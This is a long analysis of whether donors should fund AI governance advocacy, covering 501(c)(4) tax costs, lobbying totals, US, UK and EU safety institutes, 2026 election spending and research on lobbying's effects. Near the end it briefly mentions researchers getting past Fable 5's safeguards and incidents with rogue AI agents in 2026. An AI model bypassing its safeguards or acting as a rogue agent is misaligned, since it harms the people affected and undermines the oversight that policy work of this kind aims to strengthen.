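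The writer of *Stop donating to AI safety research* calculated what a donor gives up by choosing a 501(c)(4). Since 2026, US taxpayers have been unable to deduct the part of their giving that falls below 0.5% of their income, and the deduction saves top earners at most 35 cents per dollar. The cost of a gift to a charity is

cost = gift − (gift − floor) × tax rate

For someone with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity, the calculation is:

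1. The floor is 0.5% of $5 million, or $25,000.
2. The donor can deduct the other $975,000.
3. The deduction saves 35% of that, or $341,250.
4. The gift costs the donor $658,750.

The donor could therefore give $658,750 to a 501(c)(4) at the same personal cost. To do as much good as the charity would with $1 million, the 501(c)(4) would have to achieve about 1.5 times as much per dollar. That would be easy if advocacy is as neglected as the writer believes, but hard if the two groups are about equally good.

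The disadvantage disappears for small gifts. An engineer who earns $3 million can't deduct a $15,000 gift because it only equals the floor for deductions, so giving to either kind of group costs the engineer the same.

These figures leave out state taxes, which can make the deduction more valuable. The writer warns that they also don't apply to gifts of shares, because capital gains tax changes the result. Much of the expected new wealth is in Anthropic stock, so many of the donors the writer hopes to persuade would need a different calculation.

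### The lobbying comparison

*Stop donating to AI safety research* opens with two figures that need correcting. It compares more than $100 million of federal lobbying by the AI industry in 2025 with $310,000 from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which it calls "the biggest AI safety c4".

#### What the $100 million includes

Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts* found that lobbying firms earned almost $92 million from AI-related issues in the first three quarters of 2025. Companies also spent millions on their own lobbyists, so total lobbying spending above $100 million is plausible. But the lobbying firms' clients include many organisations outside the AI industry, some of them safety advocates.

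US disclosure forms also make it hard to isolate spending on AI. A filing by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) reports $230,000 for July to September 2024 across three issue areas, including the federal budget, with no breakdown. A technology company that lobbies on taxes, immigration and AI likewise reports one total. That total includes payments to outside lobbying firms, so adding company totals to those firms' income would count some money twice.

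The same problem affects figures for the largest companies. Particle's *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025* summarises a count of eight firms' lobbying spending by the campaign group Issue One. The $71 million covers every subject the firms lobbied on. It includes $8.3 million from ByteDance, whose biggest fight in Washington was over the sale of TikTok.

Counting lobbyists avoids some of these difficulties. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the campaign group Public Citizen, used five years of disclosures and found that 3,570 people lobbied on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles in 2025. That was 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. Many worked for several clients, and companies and their trade groups were the clients in 5,016 of the 6,110 lobbyist-client pairings (82%).

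Few of these lobbyists can have spent much time on catastrophic risk. Only 1,448 of the 5,016 corporate pairings were with software and services companies, and other clients included hospitals, banks and weapons makers. A lobbyist who mentioned AI a single time counted as much as a full-time specialist. The 18% without corporate clients worked for universities and unions as well as advocacy groups. The count is good evidence that legislators hear about AI mostly from business, but it doesn't show how many lobbyists oppose safety rules.

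Some AI companies lobby for rules. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $2 million between April and June on issues that included AI safety standards and export controls. Counting that money as opposition to regulation would be misleading, though the standards a company prefers may also suit its business.

#### What the $310,000 leaves out

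Americans for Responsible Innovation is also a 501(c)(4), and it spends much more on lobbying than the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. According to Legis1, a legislative data service, the group had spent $2.81 million since April 2024 by the time it added a fourth outside firm in 2026, or about $1.5 million a year. If that total counts the $980,000 for its first three outside firms twice, the group spent closer to $0.9 million a year, which fits its 2024 filing.

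The post does not consistently apply a narrow definition of an AI safety group. The writer might reply that Americans for Responsible Innovation isn't really one because its agenda is broad and has included lobbying on a law about intimate images. But the writer recommends Public First Action, which also works on child safety and jobs.

Federal lobbying is also only part of what advocacy groups do. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent a total of $2.39 million in 2024, according to tax-return data from Siviq, a database of nonprofits. If it spent about the same in 2025, about 13% of that went to federal lobbying. The rest could have paid for public communication or for work in the states, which federal disclosures do not cover.

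| Comparison for 2025 | Company side | Advocacy side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forum post's comparison | Over $100 million | $310,000 | Over 320 to 1 |
| The same industry figure against Americans for Responsible Innovation | Over $100 million | $0.9–1.5 million | At least 67 to 1 |
| OpenAI alone against Americans for Responsible Innovation | Just under $3 million | $0.9–1.5 million | About 2 or 3 to 1 |

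Safety groups clearly spend less than companies do. Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying* says that organisations focused on AI governance typically spend in the low six figures or less. But a ratio of 320 to 1, or 67 to 1, doesn't show how much good another dollar would do. In the formula for marginal value, k/x, the money behind safety advocacy is x, and company lobbying affects k. If companies can defeat anything advocates propose, k is close to zero and the small budget is no reason to give. If legislators have heard almost nothing from safety advocates, a few meetings could change their minds, and k could be high.

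### Drafting and standards

No one has published a reliable total for drafting and implementation, partly because people often do this work alongside another job. Few groups wrote model clauses that legislators could copy into a bill, such as a requirement to test for dangerous abilities before release, and Dickens suggested paying people to write them.

A commenter on Dickens's report, who sits on several international AI working groups, described a shortage of participants from outside industry in standards bodies. Large companies employ people whose whole job is to attend meetings at organisations such as ISO, which writes international technical standards. The few participants from universities and civil society fit the meetings around teaching, research and fundraising, and the commenter kept seeing the same exhausted people.

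Standards meetings can matter a great deal because laws often leave the details to standards. If an act requires "adequate" testing, the people who write the standard decide whether that means an afternoon of automated questions or several weeks of work by specialists.

The commenter had also served on funding panels and thought funders found this work harder to assess than a striking publication. It produces amendments and follow-up meetings, and outsiders may never learn who secured a particular clause. A donor would therefore need either to get expert advice or to fund people based on their reputations.

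Ten full-time specialists at an assumed $300,000 each would cost $3 million a year, less than 1% of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI in 2025. But independent experts need years to earn the standing that gets them invited to the important groups, so a donor can get results much sooner by paying to free up experienced people than by training new ones.

British advocacy groups, by contrast, may lack funded posts more than they lack applicants. A commenter on *Stop donating to AI safety research* had five or six years of lobbying experience and good contacts in the British government, but had seen only one or two suitable AI safety jobs in the previous six to twelve months. The evidence is thin because it comes from one person's job search.

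### Government bodies

Taxpayers fund state capacity, so a donor usually cannot fix a shortage directly. The three main bodies also lack different things.

#### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), replaced the US AI Safety Institute in 2025. According to the Washington think tank IFP, CAISI is expected to bring AI experts into government, develop evaluations and standards, monitor the field continuously, and help shape international standards.

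Sources disagree about CAISI's budget, but every figure is small. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), written by U.S. House members, states that Congress had given CAISI $10 million of the $55 million for all of NIST's AI work. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) gives $11 million, and IFP gives an operating budget of $15 million. At an assumed $300,000 per person, $11 million would pay for about 37 people and leave nothing for computing. METR is a similar size but has no duty to advise a government or write national standards.

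NIST has asked for $28 million for CAISI for the 2027 financial year. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told legislators that CAISI would benefit from more resources, and Representative Jay Obernolte thought it needed close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released a draft bill in June 2026 that would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026). Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law. The draft would also let federal law override state AI laws, so advocates who support it to fund CAISI might help weaken laws such as California's SB 53.

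A lack of money may not be CAISI's only problem. Senator Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test findings (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). If the reports are correct, a tenfold increase in its budget would help officials learn more about frontier models but would not inform the public.

#### The UK AI Security Institute

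By 2025 the UK institute had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million ($88 million) a year, about eight times NIST's figure for CAISI. It tests frontier models, studies safeguards and advises ministers, and is probably the best-resourced government body of its kind.

Britain's AI Security Institute has no power to stop a release, and developers give it access voluntarily. Another £10 million would pay for more tests, but only Parliament can give it new powers. Britain is therefore a poor example of a general shortage of money for state capacity, although the institute's difficulty in keeping staff could still justify higher salaries.

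#### The EU AI Office

The AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the three because it handles most of the European Commission's enforcement of the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It must assess developers' documents, follow up on serious incidents, arrange evaluations and prepare any fines.

The Commission said in 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff. Only some of them supervise frontier models, because the office also promotes AI research and the use of AI in European industry. Its budget is hard to compare with CAISI's because it is part of a larger Commission department. The commenter on Dickens's report who described the standards meetings also wrote in 2025 that the office was struggling to fill its posts.

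A larger budget might not solve this. The Commission normally hires EU citizens and pays them on fixed scales, while AI companies can offer the same specialists several times as much. Donors cannot simply top up officials' salaries, but they could pay to train Europeans who want to work at the Commission, or fund outside groups that can supply expertise under contract, as METR does.

| Body | Latest resources | Main duties | What seems scarcest |
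|---|---|---|---|
| US CAISI | $10–15 million; $28 million requested for 2027 | Evaluations, standards, monitoring and advice | Money, and perhaps freedom to publish |
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff (2025) | Testing, safety research and advice | Legal power over developers |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff across all its work (2025) | Enforcing the AI Act for general-purpose models | Technical specialists |

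### How far new money has closed the gap

Political funding has increased greatly since the figures that Dickens and Green-Lowe used. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) describes a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safety, transparency and stronger oversight. Anthropic gave the first $20 million and had given nothing more by June 2026, so about $60 million had come from other donors. The $80 million is more than five times the rough estimate of $14 million a year for all US advocacy staff, though the group may spend it over more than one year.

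Public First Action's funding shows that 501(c)(4) tax status need not keep donors away. But the group has ties to three political action committees, which fund election campaigns, and money spent on elections cannot pay for drafting bills or briefing committees. A group that has three lobbyists and does no electoral work may still be as short of money as it was in 2025.

Other established groups also seem to have more choice than before. ControlAI accepts only gifts of at least $100,000, according to *Stop donating to AI safety research*. This may mean it has enough large donors, or that its staff have no time to handle small ones. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, Dickens did not expect Americans for Responsible Innovation to struggle for money, but thought every advocacy charity on his list deserved more funding.

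Large funders have also begun to support governance work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $34 million in 2025, including about $29 million (86%) for AI work, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. The AI figure includes both technical and governance work, but the fund also offered to match donations to two groups that do advocacy, up to $1.3 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and $900,000 for Palisade Research. While such an offer lasts, each dollar donated can bring in another from the fund, unless the fund would have given that money anyway.

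Caleb Watney's arrival at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, should make it easier for the organisation to find and assess policy projects, but does not oblige it to fund lobbying. One commenter on the forum post believed that advocacy groups of both tax types were short of money, but was unsure whether they still would be a year later. Donors who read the post's figures now should ask each group what its current budget is and what it would do with more money, particularly if the group is in the United States and takes part in elections.

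## Whether more money for governance would change outcomes

Evidence that AI governance is short of money and people is not enough to justify adding more. Advocates may not know how to persuade legislators, or the law they want may do little to make AI safer.

### The argument in four premises

1. Without a law, AI companies can drop safety measures whenever they cost too much.
2. Advocates raise the chance that a good law passes.
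3. Advocates could do more if they had more money or staff.
4. The law would take effect before the most dangerous systems are in use.

Michael Dickens has given the fullest version of this argument, in posts that explain each year's donations. Dickens puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at around 50%. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, Dickens doubts that alignment researchers will solve the problem, that moderate rules would be enough, or that a campaign to pause AI will succeed. Dickens still thinks the least bad plan is a global ban on superintelligence until developers can prove it safe, and supports milder laws as possible steps towards that ban. For example, whistleblower protection could expose dangerous behaviour, and monitoring computing power would make a later shutdown easier.

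In 2024 Dickens compared policy work with technical research in a rough model. Dickens guessed that solving alignment would cost $100 billion and that the world would spend $1 billion on it. A donation to research would then change the outcome only if total spending ended up close to what is needed, which would require those guesses to be badly wrong. Dickens estimated from these inputs that policy work does about three times as much good per dollar as research. The ratio rose above 1,000 with more pessimistic inputs and fell below one if researchers had a nearly even chance of succeeding without government help.

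Dickens chose policy before building the model, and admitted that a contrary result would have led to changes in the model first. The threefold advantage therefore illustrates Dickens's views but adds little evidence for them. It also doesn't apply directly to evaluation, because most evaluators are trying to measure risks, not solve alignment.

The four premises multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that $1 million raises a law's chance of passing by 0.2 percentage points, that the law would cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, that it has a 50% chance of coming in time, and that 60% of the gift pays for work nobody else would have funded:

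0.002 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.000006

The gift lowers the risk by six in a million. If any one of the four figures is ten times too high, so is the result. Knowing only that a group is short of money helps a donor estimate the 60%, but it helps very little with the other three figures.

The first premise is mostly right. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the alignment of superintelligent AI. The team's leaders left the next year, one of them saying the team had struggled to get computing power, and the company dissolved the team. Nobody outside the company could enforce the promise. But companies do sometimes restrain themselves, as Anthropic did with Mythos, so a donor should credit a law only with the safety it adds beyond what companies would have done anyway.

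### How California and New York passed their laws

After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked a group of academics for advice. Their final report, in June 2025, favoured transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, rewrote SB 53 based on those recommendations, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

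In California, an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, which means helping to draft it and gather support. Encode and the Secure AI Project, which promotes AI safety bills in state legislatures, both sponsored SB 53. Anthropic endorsed the bill about three weeks before Newsom signed it.

The Secure AI Project also worked closely with Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes on New York's RAISE Act. The legislature passed it in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only in December, after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million.

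These cases are good evidence that a few small groups can help willing legislators pass a modest law, but much weaker evidence that advocates can win a strong one. In both states the legislature had already passed a stricter bill, and the governor refused it. More money for drafting would not have changed that, though a larger public campaign aimed at the governors might have.

Advocates have also helped defend state laws. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and PauseAI US organised a letter-writing campaign against this. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. Many governors and state attorneys general had also objected, so PauseAI US can claim only part of the credit.

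### What political scientists have found about lobbying

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues took a random sample of 98 issues that Washington lobbyists were working on, interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, and followed each issue for four years. Policy did not change on about 60% of the issues. Where it did change, the change was usually large. The side with more money was barely more likely to win.

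Baumgartner and colleagues did not conclude that money is useless, because existing policy already reflects the past victories of rich groups and most of the sides they studied were coalitions of rich and poor organisations. Their strongest finding was that existing policy is hard to change, whoever is trying. This makes it harder for advocates to win a federal licensing law but easier for them to defend SB 53, because companies that want a federal override need Congress to act.

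In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016), Karam Kang measured how lobbying spending affects whether a policy becomes law. Kang fitted a model, in which supporters and opponents of each policy choose how much to spend, to data on all federal energy legislation and energy-sector lobbying in the 2007–08 Congress. The effect was statistically significant but very small. The average return on lobbying spending was still over 130%, because the policies were worth so much to the companies.

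An invented example shows how both results can be true. If $1 million raises a policy's chance of passing by 0.2 percentage points, and the policy is worth $1.15 billion to the company, the expected gain is $2.3 million, a return of 130%. The same reasoning supports advocacy for any law that would prevent enormous harm, but it also means AI companies have good reason to spend heavily against such a law.

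Contact from voters can have larger effects. Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole (2015) ran an experiment in which constituents phoned a random selection of Michigan legislators about an anti-bullying bill. The calls raised a legislator's chance of supporting the bill by about 12 percentage points. Few organised interests oppose anti-bullying laws, so the effect on a contested AI bill would probably be smaller. Dickens chose PauseAI US for a planned $40,000 gift because it runs letter-writing campaigns and holds protests. Dickens had reviewed the research and become fairly confident that peaceful protests help, although the best studies covered nationwide protests and PauseAI's are small.

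### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

The Center for AI Policy, a 501(c)(4), tried to interest Congress in much stricter rules than California's. It proposed licences for the most advanced AI systems, independent audits and emergency powers to shut down a dangerous system. It closed in 2025 because it ran out of money.

In two years, staff at the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) held 406 meetings with congressional aides and eight briefings that reached more than 150 aides. Three offices accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills, including an edit that gave a safety office wider powers, but Congress did not adopt CAIP's licensing plan. CAIP's target budget for 2025 was $1.6 million. At that rate, two years would have cost $3.2 million, or about $7,900 per meeting if CAIP had done nothing else.

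CAIP's defenders mainly blame the funders. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran CAIP, argued that funders put far too much into research and too little into advocacy. A former staff member said that major funders employed about four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts and preferred projects with quick, visible results. Relationships in Congress can take years to produce results.

People who knew the funding world told the same staff member that CAIP's own failings mattered more. It had hired too fast, put people in unsuitable jobs and lacked technical expertise. Two members of its founding team left early amid disagreements about its direction. The staff member found this partly convincing, but said that none of the critics thought CAIP had done more harm than good.

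The Survival and Flourishing Fund had backed CAIP more than once, so at least one experienced funder thought it worth the risk. Other funders may have been right to refuse, but if every funder waits for a team with a long record, new groups will struggle to build one. CAIP closed for lack of money, but better managers might have raised it, so the closure supports only a qualified version of the third premise.

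### What the 2026 election money bought

Supporters and opponents of AI regulation both spent heavily on the US midterm elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state rules. Super PACs can spend without limit on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. Its largest donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each.

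The largest network on the other side was Public First, which backs supporters of stronger safeguards in both parties. According to Gage (2026) in *The AI factions*, Anthropic gave Public First's nonprofit arm $40 million, twice what the company had given by June. Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, campaigned against politicians they considered too close to the AI industry.

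Leading the Future had trouble raising more. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the group received no donations in the third quarter of 2026, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a $25 million gift after employees objected. By mid-October the group had spent $28.4 million and had just over $20 million left. Those sums total about half of the $100 million, so donors may not have paid all they pledged.

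According to Gage, pro-industry groups had spent $27.9 million on candidates by 6 November, and groups that wanted stricter rules had spent $44.4 million, about 1.6 times as much. However, companies spend far more on lobbying.

Bores ran in the most expensive contest, June's Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Neither network got the result it paid for, since Public First's candidate lost and Leading the Future helped another supporter of regulation win.

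| Group | Result in November |
|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Lost its three most competitive races, including a South Carolina Senate race on which it spent $4.8 million; won safe seats and a House seat in Florida |
| Public First, Democrats | All four of the candidates Gage lists won |
| Public First, Republicans | One of the five candidates Gage lists won |
| Tomorrow Together | All six of its targets lost |
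| Guardrails Alliance | All five of its targets lost |

Party affiliation explains most of this. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and predicting a Democratic win in every race would have been right for eight of Public First's nine candidates. The last two groups' targets suffered 11 defeats, but these involved only ten people because both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans. Gage also warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the swing to the Democrats.

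A political group's win rate can overstate its influence, even in an ordinary year. Fairshake, a super PAC for the cryptocurrency industry, said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, Molly White (2026) found that it had won all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only ten of 18 competitive ones. Before crediting a group with its victories, a donor should ask how many of its candidates would have won without its help.

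Voters were wary of the industry. Gage cites an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, and local voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Politicians have therefore learned that opposing AI projects can be popular. But people may vote against a data centre because of its noise or its effect on electricity bills, without caring about safety tests.

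### The estimate that political gifts do five times as much good

One commenter on *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* said that outsiders find it hard to tell which advocacy groups are effective or most in need of money. An adviser to individual donors estimates that the best gifts to politicians and political committees do about five times as much good as gifts to the best 501(c)(4) groups. This estimate is the adviser's judgement of particular opportunities, and no published calculation supports it.

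There are two reasons to think it could be right. A bill needs a legislator to introduce and fight for it, and few members of Congress know or care as much about AI safety as Bores or Wiener. Money given directly to a candidate also does more than the same amount spent by a super PAC on the race, partly because broadcasters must offer candidates their lowest advertising rates shortly before an election.

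But electing the legislator would have to be extremely valuable. Suppose $1 million in gifts raises a candidate's chance of winning by two percentage points. For those gifts to do five times as much good as $1 million given to the best advocacy group, electing the candidate would have to do as much good as giving $250 million to such groups. If the gifts raise the chance by ten points, the figure falls to $50 million.

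Research suggests that campaign spending changes few votes in general elections. Steven Levitt (1994) studied House races in which the same two candidates met more than once, which largely controls for their personal appeal. An extra $100,000, in 1990 dollars, gained a candidate less than a third of a percentage point. At that rate, $1 million today, worth roughly $400,000 then, would gain about 1.3 points at most and decide only a very close race. Spending may matter more in primaries, because voters can't use party labels to choose between candidates.

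Bores's defeat shows that a donor may end up with nothing, but it doesn't refute the estimate, since most of the $15 million for him was super PAC money and even a very good bet can lose. Direct gifts are also limited. In the 2026 elections one person could give a candidate $3,500 for the primary and $3,500 for the general election, so raising $1 million takes at least 143 donors. An engineer with $7,000 to spare can get the fivefold multiplier on all of it, but a wealthy donor who wants it on a larger sum for the same candidate needs other people to give too. Direct gifts are public, however, and could count against a donor who later wants a government job under the other party.

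### How advocacy could do harm

A failed campaign can set the issue back, whereas a failed technical project usually just wastes its money. Many funders worry most about partisanship. If voters start to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, Republicans will have a reason to block it, and a Republican president can veto any federal bill until January 2029. The 2026 results may encourage partisanship, because campaigns against Republicans looked successful and most of the Republicans Public First backed lost. Hashim expects Leading the Future to become more partisan too.

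CAIP's defenders reply that politicians will fight over AI whether or not safety groups take part, and that careful advocates can limit the damage by working with both parties. There is still room for bipartisan work. Even Leading the Future spent $200,000 to support Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. A donor concerned about partisan conflict can fund groups with Republican staff and contacts, which have fewer natural donors in AI safety.

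Opponents also accuse safety advocates of regulatory capture, or using regulation to hold back a company's competitors. Leading the Future's supporters believe that regulation protects established companies, and Anthropic's $40 million makes the charge easy to repeat. The main duties in SB 53 apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the law is poorly suited to holding back start-ups. A licensing law with high fixed costs could do so more effectively. Advocates can answer the charge more convincingly if most of their money comes from people with no stake in an AI company.

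Secrecy makes the suspicion worse. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* compares disclosure by political groups with the transparency that safety advocates demand of AI developers. Campaign disclosure has a different purpose, preventing corruption, but both let the public check what powerful organisations are doing. Nonprofits such as Public First Action don't have to publish their donors' names. They could do so voluntarily, but they would lose donors who want privacy.

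A weak law might also do harm if legislators conclude that they have dealt with the problem. Dickens considers SB 53 and the RAISE Act far too weak to prevent extinction. A flawed federal law could last for decades because Congress rarely repeals one outright, though advocates can reduce this risk by writing in an expiry date, which would force Congress to reconsider the law. New York adopted similar rules three months after SB 53 passed, and at least one member of Congress has since proposed a kill switch, which is mild evidence that weak laws don't block further progress. But SB 53 also gave Hochul a weaker model to insist on.

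Even sympathetic legislators need a specific request. Dickens thinks nobody knows how to write a rule that would make superintelligent AI safe, and prefers a ban partly for that reason. A ban is simpler to describe, but it still needs a definition of what is banned and a way to detect cheating. If one group asks Congress to require published safety plans and another asks it to stop the technology, a confused aide may decide to wait until the groups agree.

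The shortage of experienced advocates limits how quickly new money could help. In 2025 no fellowship trained people specifically for AI safety advocacy, and most working advocates had at least ten years' experience. A commenter on *Stop donating to AI safety research* suggested hiring policy specialists who had lost their jobs at USAID, the US foreign aid agency. They would need to learn about AI, but they already know how Washington works, which probably takes longer to learn.

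### Incidents and the time left to legislate

The fourth premise is the most doubtful if AI advances as fast as some developers expect. Hashim and Irwin quote Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who thinks AI could become capable of fully improving itself in 2027. California took 23 months from the introduction of SB 1047 to the day SB 53 took effect. New York will have taken about 22 months when the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A federal bill introduced that day and moving at the same speed would take effect in late 2028. If Clark is right, a new campaign for an ordinary law would probably finish too late to affect how companies build the first such systems, although the law could still govern how they use them.

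Governments can move much faster when something frightens them. US officials forced Fable 5 offline within days of hearing that researchers had got past its safeguards. Hashim similarly argues that in the elections, the year's incidents with rogue AI agents and the backlash to them left Leading the Future with positions that no amount of money could rescue. After those incidents, the US government's Super Intelligence Force used its first meeting, in October 2026, to commission a report on AI risks and ask for an incident reporting system. On this view, events matter more than advocates, and both sides wasted much of their money.

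The history of the 1962 US drug law suggests that preparation matters as well. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, and his bill was struggling in Congress when Americans learned in July 1962 that the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. Congress passed a strengthened version within three months. Although the disaster was about safety, the law also covered effectiveness, largely because Kefauver had already been arguing for it and his bill was ready when legislators wanted to act quickly.

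Dickens similarly argues that most of the expected value of protests comes from the small chance that they grow very large, perhaps after an incident that alarms the public. Until then, a protest group may produce few visible results, so funders who judge it by the laws it helps pass each year will tend to stop funding it too early.

Preparing for an incident is fairly cheap. Ten experienced people who draft bills and keep in touch with congressional offices would cost about $9 million over three years, assuming $300,000 per person per year. The money would be wasted if no incident occurred, or if officials responded with an emergency order and ignored the drafts, as they did with Fable 5. It would be most useful if Congress decided to act and had only a few weeks to choose a text.
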